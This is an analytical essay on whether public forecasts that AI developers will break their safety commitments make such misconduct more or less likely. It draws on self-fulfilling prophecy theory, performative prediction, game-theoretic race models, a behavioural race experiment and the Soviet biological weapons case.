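# Whether predicting misconduct by AI developers makes it more likely

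## What it means for a prediction of misconduct to cause misconduct

A prediction is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Sociologists and economists have studied both kinds for about a century, mostly in bank runs, elections and market prices. Critics, forecasters and rival companies often predict in public that one of the companies building the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind (developers, for short), will break its safety commitments, skip precautions that it has itself called necessary, or hide risks, all of which count as misconduct here. If other people act on these predictions, the predictions may change how much misconduct occurs, but it is not obvious whether they increase or reduce it.

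Suppose a critic predicts in March that a developer will release its next model without finishing the safety tests it promised, and in September the developer does exactly that. The prediction may have had no effect, because the company was going to skip the tests anyway. It may have made the misconduct more likely by persuading a rival to hurry, which put pressure on the developer. It could even have made the misconduct less likely, if skipping the tests was almost certain before the prediction and the attention lowered the chance to 50%, but the developer still skipped them.

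The three histories differ in the influence of the prediction, meaning the chance of misconduct if the critic publishes minus the chance if she keeps quiet. Accuracy is how well the prediction matches what happens, whatever the cause. Anyone can check accuracy in a newspaper archive, but not influence, because that also depends on what would have happened if the critic had made the other choice.

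### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named this phenomenon in 1948. His paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* describes it as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the false belief come true. His example is an invented bank in 1932, the Last National, which is solvent and holds much of its money in liquid form. A rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and the bank fails because no bank can repay everyone at once. Afterwards, the people who spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof that they were right all along. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

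In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", and set it aside. Later scholars have mostly neglected it too. That gap matters here because a critic who predicts misconduct may well be hoping to prevent it.

Merton's definition starts from a belief that is false at the outset, which fits a rumour about a bank's solvency better than a forecast that misconduct has a 40% chance. The sociologist Michael Biggs offers a more usable test in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), where he asks what would have happened if the belief had been different. For example, when a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted and the pupil does well, the belief helped to cause the result if he would have done worse under a teacher who thought him mediocre. If he would have done just as well, the belief merely reflected his ability. Biggs also requires that the people involved misunderstand what they are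 doing, as panicking depositors do. That requirement is best dropped for developers, because a rival may know that its own haste makes others hasty, and the prediction that prompted its haste would still have raised the chance of misconduct.

The test also identifies beliefs that excuse misconduct without causing it. Merton applied his idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy mainly to racial discrimination in America, where whites justified poor schooling for black children by the belief that they were inferior. Biggs suspects that this belief was largely a rationalisation for hatred and fear, so that changing it alone would have changed little. Similarly, a developer that blames a dropped precaution on what it expected of its rivals may be rationalising a decision it made for other reasons.

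The evidence on how often beliefs fulfil themselves comes from banks and classrooms, not AI companies, and most of it concerns beliefs that people held, not predictions that someone published. Merton's own example, a sound bank ruined by a run, is weaker than its fame suggests. Runs did hit sound American banks. Researchers could not distinguish the banks that suspended withdrawals in the panic of 1893 and later reopened from those that came through unscathed. But those banks reopened, whereas the banks that failed in the 1930s already differed in their finances from those that survived, including in the Chicago panic of 1932, where Biggs places Merton's parable. Biggs found scant evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks, which kept the confidence of their large depositors, who knew more about the books.

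Classroom experiments give clearer evidence, because the researchers planted the belief themselves. They told teachers that certain randomly chosen pupils had unusual potential. In a meta-analysis that Biggs cites, when the deception came at the start of the school year, these pupils outscored the rest on IQ tests by 0.32 standard deviations, a modest effect that put 63% of them above the median of the control group. Yet the expectations that teachers formed on their own mostly matched the pupils' earlier results. So a belief can help make itself true, but in these settings most beliefs seem to reflect what is already there. Predictions of misconduct by AI developers probably also owe at least some of their accuracy to foresight.

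Merton thought that whether a fear fulfils itself depends on institutions. He reported that about 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929, and only 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws. An insured depositor who hears that the bank is doomed has little reason to withdraw money, so a rumour that could ruin a bank without deposit insurance can be harmless with it. A decline in runs cannot explain the whole drop, however, because, as Biggs notes, runs caused only a small share of the suspensions of the 1920s.

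### Kinds of statement and their audiences

A newspaper column about a developer can contain several kinds of statement that readers easily run together.

A prediction of misconduct is a claim about what a developer will do, such as release a model next year without the tests it promised. A report of past misconduct is a claim about what the developer has already done. Reports also lead people to expect more misconduct, but they bring evidence that exposes the developer to lawsuits, resignations and hearings. If the developer then behaves better, the reason may be that exposure rather than anyone's expectations.

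An accusation about motives, such as "they only care about revenue", doesn't specify an event or date. Readers will draw predictions from it, but nobody can score it for accuracy, and it tends to make all of the company's promises less credible. A conditional warning is a prediction that misconduct will follow unless someone takes a specific step, such as giving outside auditors access to the model. If the auditors get access and nothing goes wrong, the warning was not mistaken and may have helped prevent misconduct, whereas an unconditional prediction would have been wrong.

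Evidence about the effects of one kind of statement does not automatically apply to another. If employees behave worse after reading about a past fraud, it takes a further argument to conclude that forecasts of fraud would have the same effect.

These statements have an effect only when somebody acts on them. Rivals may hurry, or see a chance to stand out as the careful company. Staff may leave, or stay and push for more testing. Customers can go elsewhere, investors can ask for reassurance or faster development, and legislators can write rules. The developer's own managers also read the press, and may conclude that nobody will believe them whatever they do.

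Biggs classifies the ways a target can fulfil a belief by how far the target shares that belief. A pupil who accepts a teacher's low opinion may rationally study less. If police mistake a crowd for a violent mob and attack it, the crowd may fight back without accepting the police's view of it. In a middle case, the target sees that others' expectations differ from its self-image and deliberately lives up or down to them. Rivals, customers, investors and legislators who expect misconduct would mostly affect a developer as the police affect the crowd, by changing its incentives. Acceptance of the prediction matters more for the developer's managers and staff.

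These audiences can act on a prediction without being sure that it is right. Biggs points out that a depositor loses little by withdrawing from a sound bank but loses everything by staying in a bad one, so running on a rumour is rational. He adds that some people gain by spreading false beliefs. A company that predicts misconduct by its competitor has an interest in customers believing the prediction.

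People's reactions to a prediction can make it more or less likely to come true, depending on how they respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". A group of trackers tends to make a forecast they believe come true, while a group of hermits tends to make it fail. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam are hermits, as are people who contribute to a common good only when they think it is in danger.

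### Can a public forecast be right if people react to it?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast in ways that changed the outcome. Two replies published in 1954 concluded that a correct public forecast is possible in principle even though people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* examined market prices. Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts considered voters who switch to the leader or the underdog.

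Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the argument in its simplest form. Let the forecast be a number between 0 and 1, and let *R* be the rule that turns each published forecast into an outcome, also between 0 and 1. A published forecast *ŷ* is correct if the outcome it produces is the same number: *ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*). Now draw a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal. Mark the outcome that follows a forecast of 0 somewhere on the left edge and the outcome that follows a forecast of 1 somewhere on the right edge. A pencil that goes from the first mark to the second without leaving the paper or the square must touch the diagonal. At that point the forecast comes true after publication. (With more than one variable, a result in topology called Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same job.)

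*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) describes the 1954 papers as a response to Merton which showed only that a correct prediction was possible. Palacio-Vera stresses that to find it, the forecaster would have to know the whole rule *R*, including how far people will believe her. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had found that in a market model with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

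Even if a published forecast of misconduct is correct, that doesn't settle whether publishing it did good or harm.

### The response curve

Write *p* for the chance of misconduct that people expect and *m* for the actual chance. The response curve is the function that gives *m* for each *p*. The simplest curve that can slope either way is a straight line:

*m* = *a* + *bp*

Suppose the actual chance of misconduct is *m* = *a* + *bp*, where *p* is the chance people expect, *a* is the chance if nobody expected any, and *b* is the amount by which the actual chance moves for each unit of expected chance. Expecting misconduct makes it more likely if *b* is positive and less likely if *b* is negative, and has no effect if *b* is zero. If everyone believes a forecast *p*, it is correct when *m* = *p*. Substituting gives *p* = *a* + *bp*, so the correct forecast is *a*/(1 − *b*).

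If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 in one industry, and *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.5 in another, the correct forecast is 0.4 in both (0.2/0.5 in the first and 0.6/1.5 in the second).

| Expected chance of misconduct | Actual chance if *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5 | Actual chance if *a* = 0.6, *b* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A forecaster who puts the chance of misconduct at 40% is right in both industries. If nobody had expected misconduct, its chance would have been 20% in the industry where expecting it makes it more likely and 60% in the one where expecting it makes it less likely, so the forecast's influence is +20 percentage points in the first and −20 in the second. Withdrawing the forecast, if that returned expectations to zero, would halve misconduct in the first industry and raise it by half in the second. The forecaster's track record can't show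 which industry she is in, because a correct forecast gives only one point on the curve relating expected to actual misconduct, and a line of any slope can pass through one point. Learning the slope requires observing what happens when people expect something else.

The right baseline is seldom zero. If people would have expected *p*₀ without the publication and expect *p*₁ with it, the publication's influence is *b*(*p*₁ − *p*₀). Under this model, a critic who repeats what everyone already believes therefore has no influence, however steep the curve is.

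In the bottom row of the table, an alarmist who predicts a misconduct rate of 0.8 is off by 0.2 where alarm increases misconduct and by 0.6 where alarm reduces it. Her exaggeration therefore looks more accurate in the industry where it does harm. If she then publishes each observed rate as her next forecast, her forecasts go from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 in the harmful case, and from 0.8 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.35 in the helpful one. Both sequences settle at 0.4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such resting points to echo chambers, because the data observed there never contradict the forecast.

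All this assumes that people believe the forecast completely. Suppose they start from an expectation of zero and move only halfway to whatever she publishes. The correct forecast is then about 0.27 in the first industry (0.2/0.75) and 0.48 in the second (0.6/1.25). The correct forecast therefore depends on how much people believe it, which is Palacio-Vera's point about credibility.

Accurate forecasts can influence outcomes in nonlinear settings too. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that shape outcomes and still match them on average. Someone who looked only at the resulting data might conclude that she had predicted events well without affecting them.

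Forecasts can be right on average and still be bad, as an example of Perdomo's shows. Put in terms of misconduct, the example sets the actual chance at the expected chance plus 0.01 when people expect 0.5 or less, and at the expected chance minus 0.01 when they expect more. A forecaster who randomly publishes either 0.5 or a number just above it is right on average, but her average squared error is about 0.25, roughly the worst score available. She would do far better, with an error of 0.01, by announcing 0 or 1. Misconduct would then happen one time in a hundred if she announced 0 and ninety-nine times in a hundred if she announced 1. A forecaster rewarded only for her accuracy score would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering", as opposed to "learning", for gaining accuracy by changing the outcome to fit the forecast.

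### Where a straight line misleads

A chance cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so a steep line gives impossible values near the ends. This is a minor problem compared with thresholds. The 1954 proof requires a curve without jumps, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites Richard Henshel's objection that social reactions are rarely so smooth, which would mean that the proof rarely applies. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors, who often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted success falls below a fixed cut-off but not to pupils just above it.

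Legislators may behave the same way. Suppose they step in only when people put the chance of misconduct above one half, and that the chance is 0.8 if they stay out and 0.2 if they step in. Then no single forecast can be correct. If people believe a forecast of one half or less, legislators stay out and the chance is 0.8. If people believe a higher forecast, legislators step in and the chance falls to 0.2.

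Now suppose the audience consists of rivals who cut corners only when they expect others to, again with a threshold at one half. If the forecast is below the threshold, the chance of misconduct is 0.2, and if it is above, the chance is 0.8. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 are both correct if people believe them, so publishing 0.8 instead of 0.2 adds 0.6 to the chance of misconduct without making the forecaster less accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes procedures in which a forecaster keeps adjusting her forecast to the outcomes it produces. She ends at a correct forecast, but which one can depend on where she started.

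A prediction may lead people to bring about an outcome they all dislike. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of a predicted fall in a share price that leads investors to sell and so causes the fall. Such an outcome can persist if each person does better by going along with it.

The line also uses one expectation and one slope for all audiences, although rivals and legislators read different things and react in opposite directions. If a given rise in rivals' expectations adds 0.2 to the chance of misconduct and the same rise among legislators subtracts 0.2, a prediction that raises both groups' expectations by that amount has no net effect. The same prediction would make misconduct more likely if it appeared in a trade newsletter that only rivals read, and less likely if it were given as committee testimony that rivals didn't hear. An overall estimate near zero could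 therefore be the sum of two strong, opposite effects, so it makes sense to examine the audiences separately.

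## How expecting rivals to cut corners changes a developer's choice

Rival developers have the most obvious reason of any readers to respond to a prediction of misconduct by committing misconduct themselves. Whether they do depends on what a careful company could lose if its rival is careless.

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model and must choose between finishing their safety tests and cutting corners. Neither knows what the other will choose. The table gives a developer's payoff, in arbitrary units that cover profit, reputation and anything else it values.

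| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best when both are careful, perhaps because customers then trust the whole industry. A company that is careful alone loses the market and gets nothing. This is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be, and otherwise prefers to cut corners.

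The table also shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will be careful for care to be the better choice. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is careful (one minus the expected chance of misconduct). The average payoff is 4*q* for care and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, for cutting corners. Care is better when 4*q* is greater than *q* + 2, that is, when *q* is above 2/3.

A company that puts the chance of its rival taking care at 0.8 expects a payoff of 3.2 from taking care and 2.8 from cutting corners, so it finishes its tests. If a public forecast lowers that estimate to 0.6, the expected payoffs become 2.4 and 2.6, and the company skips its tests. A forecast that lowers the estimate by the same amount, from 0.95 to 0.75, doesn't change the company's choice. A company can therefore believe a forecast completely and still act as before, provided its estimate stays on the same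 side of two-thirds.

If a company that cuts corners against a careful rival captures the market, the 3 in the table becomes 5. Cutting corners then yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if it isn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, but both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Forecasts don't cause this outcome, because the company would cut corners at any value of *q*.

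### What moves the threshold

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the condition for any set of payoffs. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. Let *a* be the payoff when both companies are careful, *b* the payoff to a careful company whose rival cuts corners, *c* the payoff to cutting corners against a careful rival, and *d* the payoff when both cut corners. Care is rational if *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* exceeds *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*. In an assurance game, where *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, this rearranges to:

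*q* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)]

Askell and colleagues draw from it five conditions that favour cooperation: more confidence in the other company, more to gain from mutual care, less to lose from being careful alone, less to gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome when everyone cuts corners. A forecast of misconduct affects the first. Laws and customers mostly affect the other four, and can make the forecast harmless. If a regulator fines a company 1 unit for cutting corners, *c* falls to 2 and *d* to 1, and the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-third. The forecast that lowered confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 then changes nobody's choice, much as a rumour about a bank changes little once the government has insured the deposits. Askell and colleagues think something like this explains why drug companies, which also profit from being first, have not kept lowering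 their safety standards to beat each other.

Real developers release one model after another, and repetition can make forecasts matter again even in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues point out that the threat of retaliation changes the character of the game. Suppose that after each release there is an 80% chance of another, so that the companies expect five in all. Each company chooses between always cutting corners and a retaliating policy, which is to be careful until the rival first cuts corners and then cut corners for good. Two retaliators each earn 4 per release, or 20 in total. A company that always cuts corners against a retaliator gets 5 once and 2 on each of the four later releases, or 13 in total, while the retaliator gets 8. Two companies that always cut corners get 10 each. With these totals, the formula gives a threshold of 2/9, or about 22%, for the chance that the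 rival is a retaliator. The repeated game is therefore an assurance game again, but only a very bleak forecast, one that put that chance below 22%, would lead a company to cut corners.

Caution can also be the better response to a reckless rival. Suppose cutting corners against a careful rival still has a payoff of 5, but two hasty releases at once would cause an accident that leaves each company with −1. If *q* is the probability that the rival is careful, the expected payoff is still 4*q* for care and is now 5*q* − (1 − *q*) for cutting corners, so care is better when *q* is below one half. These companies behave like Palacio-Vera's hermits, and a prediction that the rival will cut corners makes them more careful. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured for AI developers.

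### Why publication adds to the effect

When a newspaper publishes a forecast, a company learns something about its rival and also learns what its rival has just read. Knowing what the rival has read can matter more than the forecast's information about the rival.

Suppose each of two companies has a 20% chance of running short of money, in which case it cuts corners whatever it expects of the other. Company A has the payoffs in the first table, so it needs to be two-thirds confident that Company B will be careful before it is careful itself. Company B gets 3 from cutting corners whatever A does, so it needs to be 75% confident that A will be careful. Each is 80% confident that the other will be careful, so each is careful unless it runs short of money.

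An analyst then concludes that the real chance of running short is 30%. If she tells each company in confidence, and neither suspects that the other has heard, each becomes 70% sure that the other will be careful. That is enough for A to stay careful but too low for B, which cuts corners. If she publishes the figure, A knows that B has read it and can work out that B is now certain to cut corners, so A does too. Her 30% estimate of forced corner-cutting was correct, but publishing it led both companies to cut corners for certain.

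The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin gave the general result in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, people want their actions to match the facts and also to match what others do. Each has a private signal of the facts and sees one public signal. Write *α* for the precision of the public signal, *β* for that of the private one, and *r* for the weight people put on matching others. The weight they give the public signal is then:

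*α* / [*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)]

When people have no wish to match others, they give equally precise public and private signals equal weight. If *r*, the strength of that wish, is one half, the public signal gets two-thirds of the weight because it is a better guide to what others will do, even though everyone knows it is no more accurate. Its errors push everyone in the same direction, and Morris and Shin showed that making a public signal more precise can leave people worse off. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this can happen only if the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as the private ones, which he thought unlikely for central banks, the subject of most of the debate. Such a large gap seems more plausible when an outsider makes a forecast about a company whose rivals can learn about it by hiring its former staff.

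Keeping forecasts of misconduct secret is not an obvious remedy, because a careful company has good reason to want them. If its rival is about to cut corners, a warning lets the company cut corners too and get 2 instead of the 0 it would get by staying careful. The public, however, would prefer that the company stay careful.

### What models of an AI race assume

The payoffs used so far are invented, but several groups have derived payoffs from assumptions about how a race works. This makes it possible to identify where expectations about rivals would matter in each model.

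Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Teams differ in capability, and each picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

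Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the chance of avoiding disaster, the laggard can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *d*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The laggard therefore overtakes if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader goes no higher than that. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With *e* at 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

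In this model, learning that a rival is close behind increases danger more than learning that it is careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger tends to rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A rival's carelessness still matters because it makes losing worse. For a team with *e* at 0.5, losing to a rival whose safety level is 0.9 is worth 0.45, while losing to one whose level is 0.5 is worth 0.25. A team that hears its rival is reckless therefore has more reason to win, and can justify racing as being for everyone's good.

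In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated the AI race because, they write, data on it is not easy to get. In the simulation, 100 virtual players raced in pairs and copied the strategies that did best. A player could always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Unsafe players moved faster but risked a setback that would erase all their gains.

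In a short race, where the final prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, the results depend on the speed advantage and the setback risk. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off when all are safe if the risk is above 33%, but safe strategies spread by imitation only if it is above 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these figures the dilemma zone, where regulation would help. Below 33%, the players do better if all of them are unsafe, and rules that slow them down do more harm than good. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize, the safe and copying strategies did far better. At a setback risk of 60%, for instance, unsafe players dominated short races but lost out in long ones.

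These players copy success and hold no expectations, but algebra on the same payoffs shows how sure they would need to be that a rival will be safe before choosing safety themselves. Two equally fast players split the prize, and an unsafe player beats a safe one outright. At a speed advantage of 1.5, if the setback risk is below 67%, being unsafe has the higher expected payoff however sure a player is that its rival will be safe. This range covers most of the dilemma zone, and within it a forecast of misconduct would not change a rival's choice. At a risk of 70%, a player should be safe only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will be. That threshold falls to 50% at a risk of 78%, and to 18% at a risk of 90%. Expectations therefore matter in this model only when cutting corners is very dangerous to the company that does it.

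*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closest to separating the two kinds of race. In the paper's model, two firms decide whether to release a system now or wait one period and test it. Releasing now loses money on average because the system may be unsafe, but a firm that releases first keeps more than half of the later market. In the simplest version, tests are perfect and firms that release together share both the market and the losses.

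Suppose a firm that releases alone expects to lose 10, firms that release together each expect to lose 5, and not letting the rival go first is worth some further amount. If that amount is 12, both firms rush to release whatever they expect the other to do. If it is 3, both wait. If it is 7, a firm is 3 worse off by rushing when its rival waits, but 2 better off by rushing when its rival also rushes. Both waiting and both rushing are then stable outcomes, although each firm is 5 better off if both wait. Choi and colleagues call the outcome where both rush a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". With these numbers, a firm rushes if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to rush, so a forecast that raised this chance from 50% to 70% could start the race.

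They also find cases that run the other way. If a firm's own tests are poor and its system closely resembles its rival's, it may prefer to let the rival release first and learn from what happens. Expecting a hasty rival then makes it wait. (Not every early release is misconduct in the sense used here.)

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a University of Chicago paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed when there are more competitors. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the UChicago News article *Competition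 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Another of their results bears more directly on predictions. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A critic who persuades the industry that the firm will break its commitment would presumably weaken this effect. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model commitments, not predictions about them, and a critic who gets the commitment enforced would strengthen it. (Some developers' own safety policies contain clauses that make their commitments depend on what rivals do.)

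In all four models, companies can end up in a dangerous race even when they understand each other perfectly and nobody spreads alarm. A pessimistic forecast would make things worse under only some of the conditions the models cover, and those conditions are narrower than general talk of self-fulfilling prophecies might suggest.

### Talk of a race

People may also respond to how others describe the competition. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. It makes haste look necessary and leaves less room to deliberate about how to develop AI well. It may also start a real race, whose dangers include neglect of safety and a higher risk of conflict.

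Such talk could lower a company's confidence that its rival will be careful, as any forecast of misconduct does. It could also change what the company thinks is at stake. If managers come to believe that first place is worth everything and second place is worth nothing, they may read the 3 in the first table as a 5. They would then think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and no reassurance about the rival would change their choice. This second harm is probably harder to undo, since a rival can show that it is careful more easily than it can show that coming second is bearable.

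Askell and colleagues share the worry. They describe spirals in which one company's visible loss of trust gives the other a reason to trust it less. A little forgiveness can stop a single misreading from setting off such a spiral. They also warn that needlessly adversarial rhetoric about AI development may become self-fulfilling, as may treating companies as if they cared only about profit, although their own analysis often does this for simplicity. These game-theoretic arguments come from employees of a company that critics often accuse of misconduct. Neither Askell and colleagues nor Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh measured whether rhetoric had changed a company's conduct.

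Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions the payoffs of racing. She writes that people are certainly racing, but that this doesn't show that going fast is in their interest. She compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' behavior is a poor guide to whether a city should want a horse of its own.

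If Grace is right, cutting corners pays less than the companies think. If the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival is 1 instead of 3, a developer needs to be only 40% confident that its rival will be careful, down from 67%, for care to be the better choice. If cutting corners also pays less than 0 when the rival does it too, care is better at every level of confidence, and a forecast of misconduct can do harm only if developers are mistaken about the payoffs. The 2026 post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* summarizes the usual reply as "if we don't build it, then they will". Grace objects that this assumes the others are immovably committed to winning, and so excuses people from trying to coordinate.

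Her image leaves out that a catastrophe in the Chicago model harms all the firms, whichever one causes it. A city that keeps its own horse outside is safe from the soldiers hidden in that horse, so restraint is worth more to her cities than to the firms. But a shared catastrophe doesn't by itself make haste attractive, and estimating how much one company's restraint lowers the total danger would take evidence that neither the image nor the model provides.

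### An experiment with 338 players

The most relevant evidence on behaviour comes from an online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026). Participants played in anonymous pairs, each acting for a company in a technological race. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw the other's choice.

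Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each in a round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

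These rules contain an assurance game. The table shows the average payoff for players who choose the same option in every round of a nine-round race, which is the expected length. The last column shows the threshold calculated from the formula.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Confidence needed to choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Unsafe always pays more |
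| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 3% |

Players could also change their choice during a race. When Fernández Domingos and Han included strategies that copy the rival's last move, the best ones started with Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% and started with Safe only at 90%. On either analysis, players who understood the incentives should have been much more careful at 90% than at 60%.

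Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and neither held. The first was that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher, but participants chose it 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. The second was that people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe, and it did not.

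Participants in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and recruited it months after the others had begun. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

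The result most relevant to predictions came from an unplanned analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

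The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers had also registered a statistical model that let each pair have its own general tendency towards Unsafe. In that model, the coefficient was only 0.282, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). So part of the larger figure may come from pairs in which both players leaned towards Unsafe from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the association as causal, because each choice depends on everything both players did before. Most of the variation from round to round remains unexplained.

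The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, and a player who was behind was more likely to. This effect was barely significant in one version of the regression (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those in front slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

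The experimenters also fitted a simulation in which strategies spread by imitation. It reproduced the broad pattern, with more Unsafe play at 10% and little difference between the other groups, but only when imitation was quite noisy. In the best-fitting version, a player who compares earnings with someone earning 50 units more copies that person's strategy only about 62% of the time.

Even if a rival's Unsafe choice provokes Unsafe choices, forecasts of such choices might not. The players saw what their rival had done, which is closer to a report of past misconduct than to a prediction. Someone who answers Unsafe with Unsafe may expect the rival to choose it again, but may also be retaliating or copying what looks like a good idea. The researchers asked about expectations only after the game, in a free-text question, and didn't use the answers in their regressions. Assigning forecasts at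 random in the same game would separate expectation from the other motives. The players were also members of the public playing for a few pounds, without the staff, customers or lawyers who might restrain or encourage a developer.

### Soviet suspicion of American cheating

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a case with far higher stakes, though it involved states rather than developers. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development and stockpiling. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former facilities in 1991.

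Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, suggested in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged this belief. It had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. If the reports persuaded Soviet leaders that the ban was a sham, then a false claim that one party was cheating helped cause the other to cheat. In the first table's terms, the Soviet Union cheated to avoid being the careful player, who gets 0.

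How much the deception mattered is disputed. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas examine it in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), but they also describe other causes. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Around 1970 a group of scientists, prominently including the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, urged the leadership to put the new molecular biology to military use, which also promised money and standing for a field the state had long suppressed. These motives would have existed whatever the Americans were doing, and suspicion of the enemy may have served partly as a justification. Biggs suspects the same of the beliefs behind racial discrimination. The records that might show what the leaders believed when they made the decision remain largely closed.

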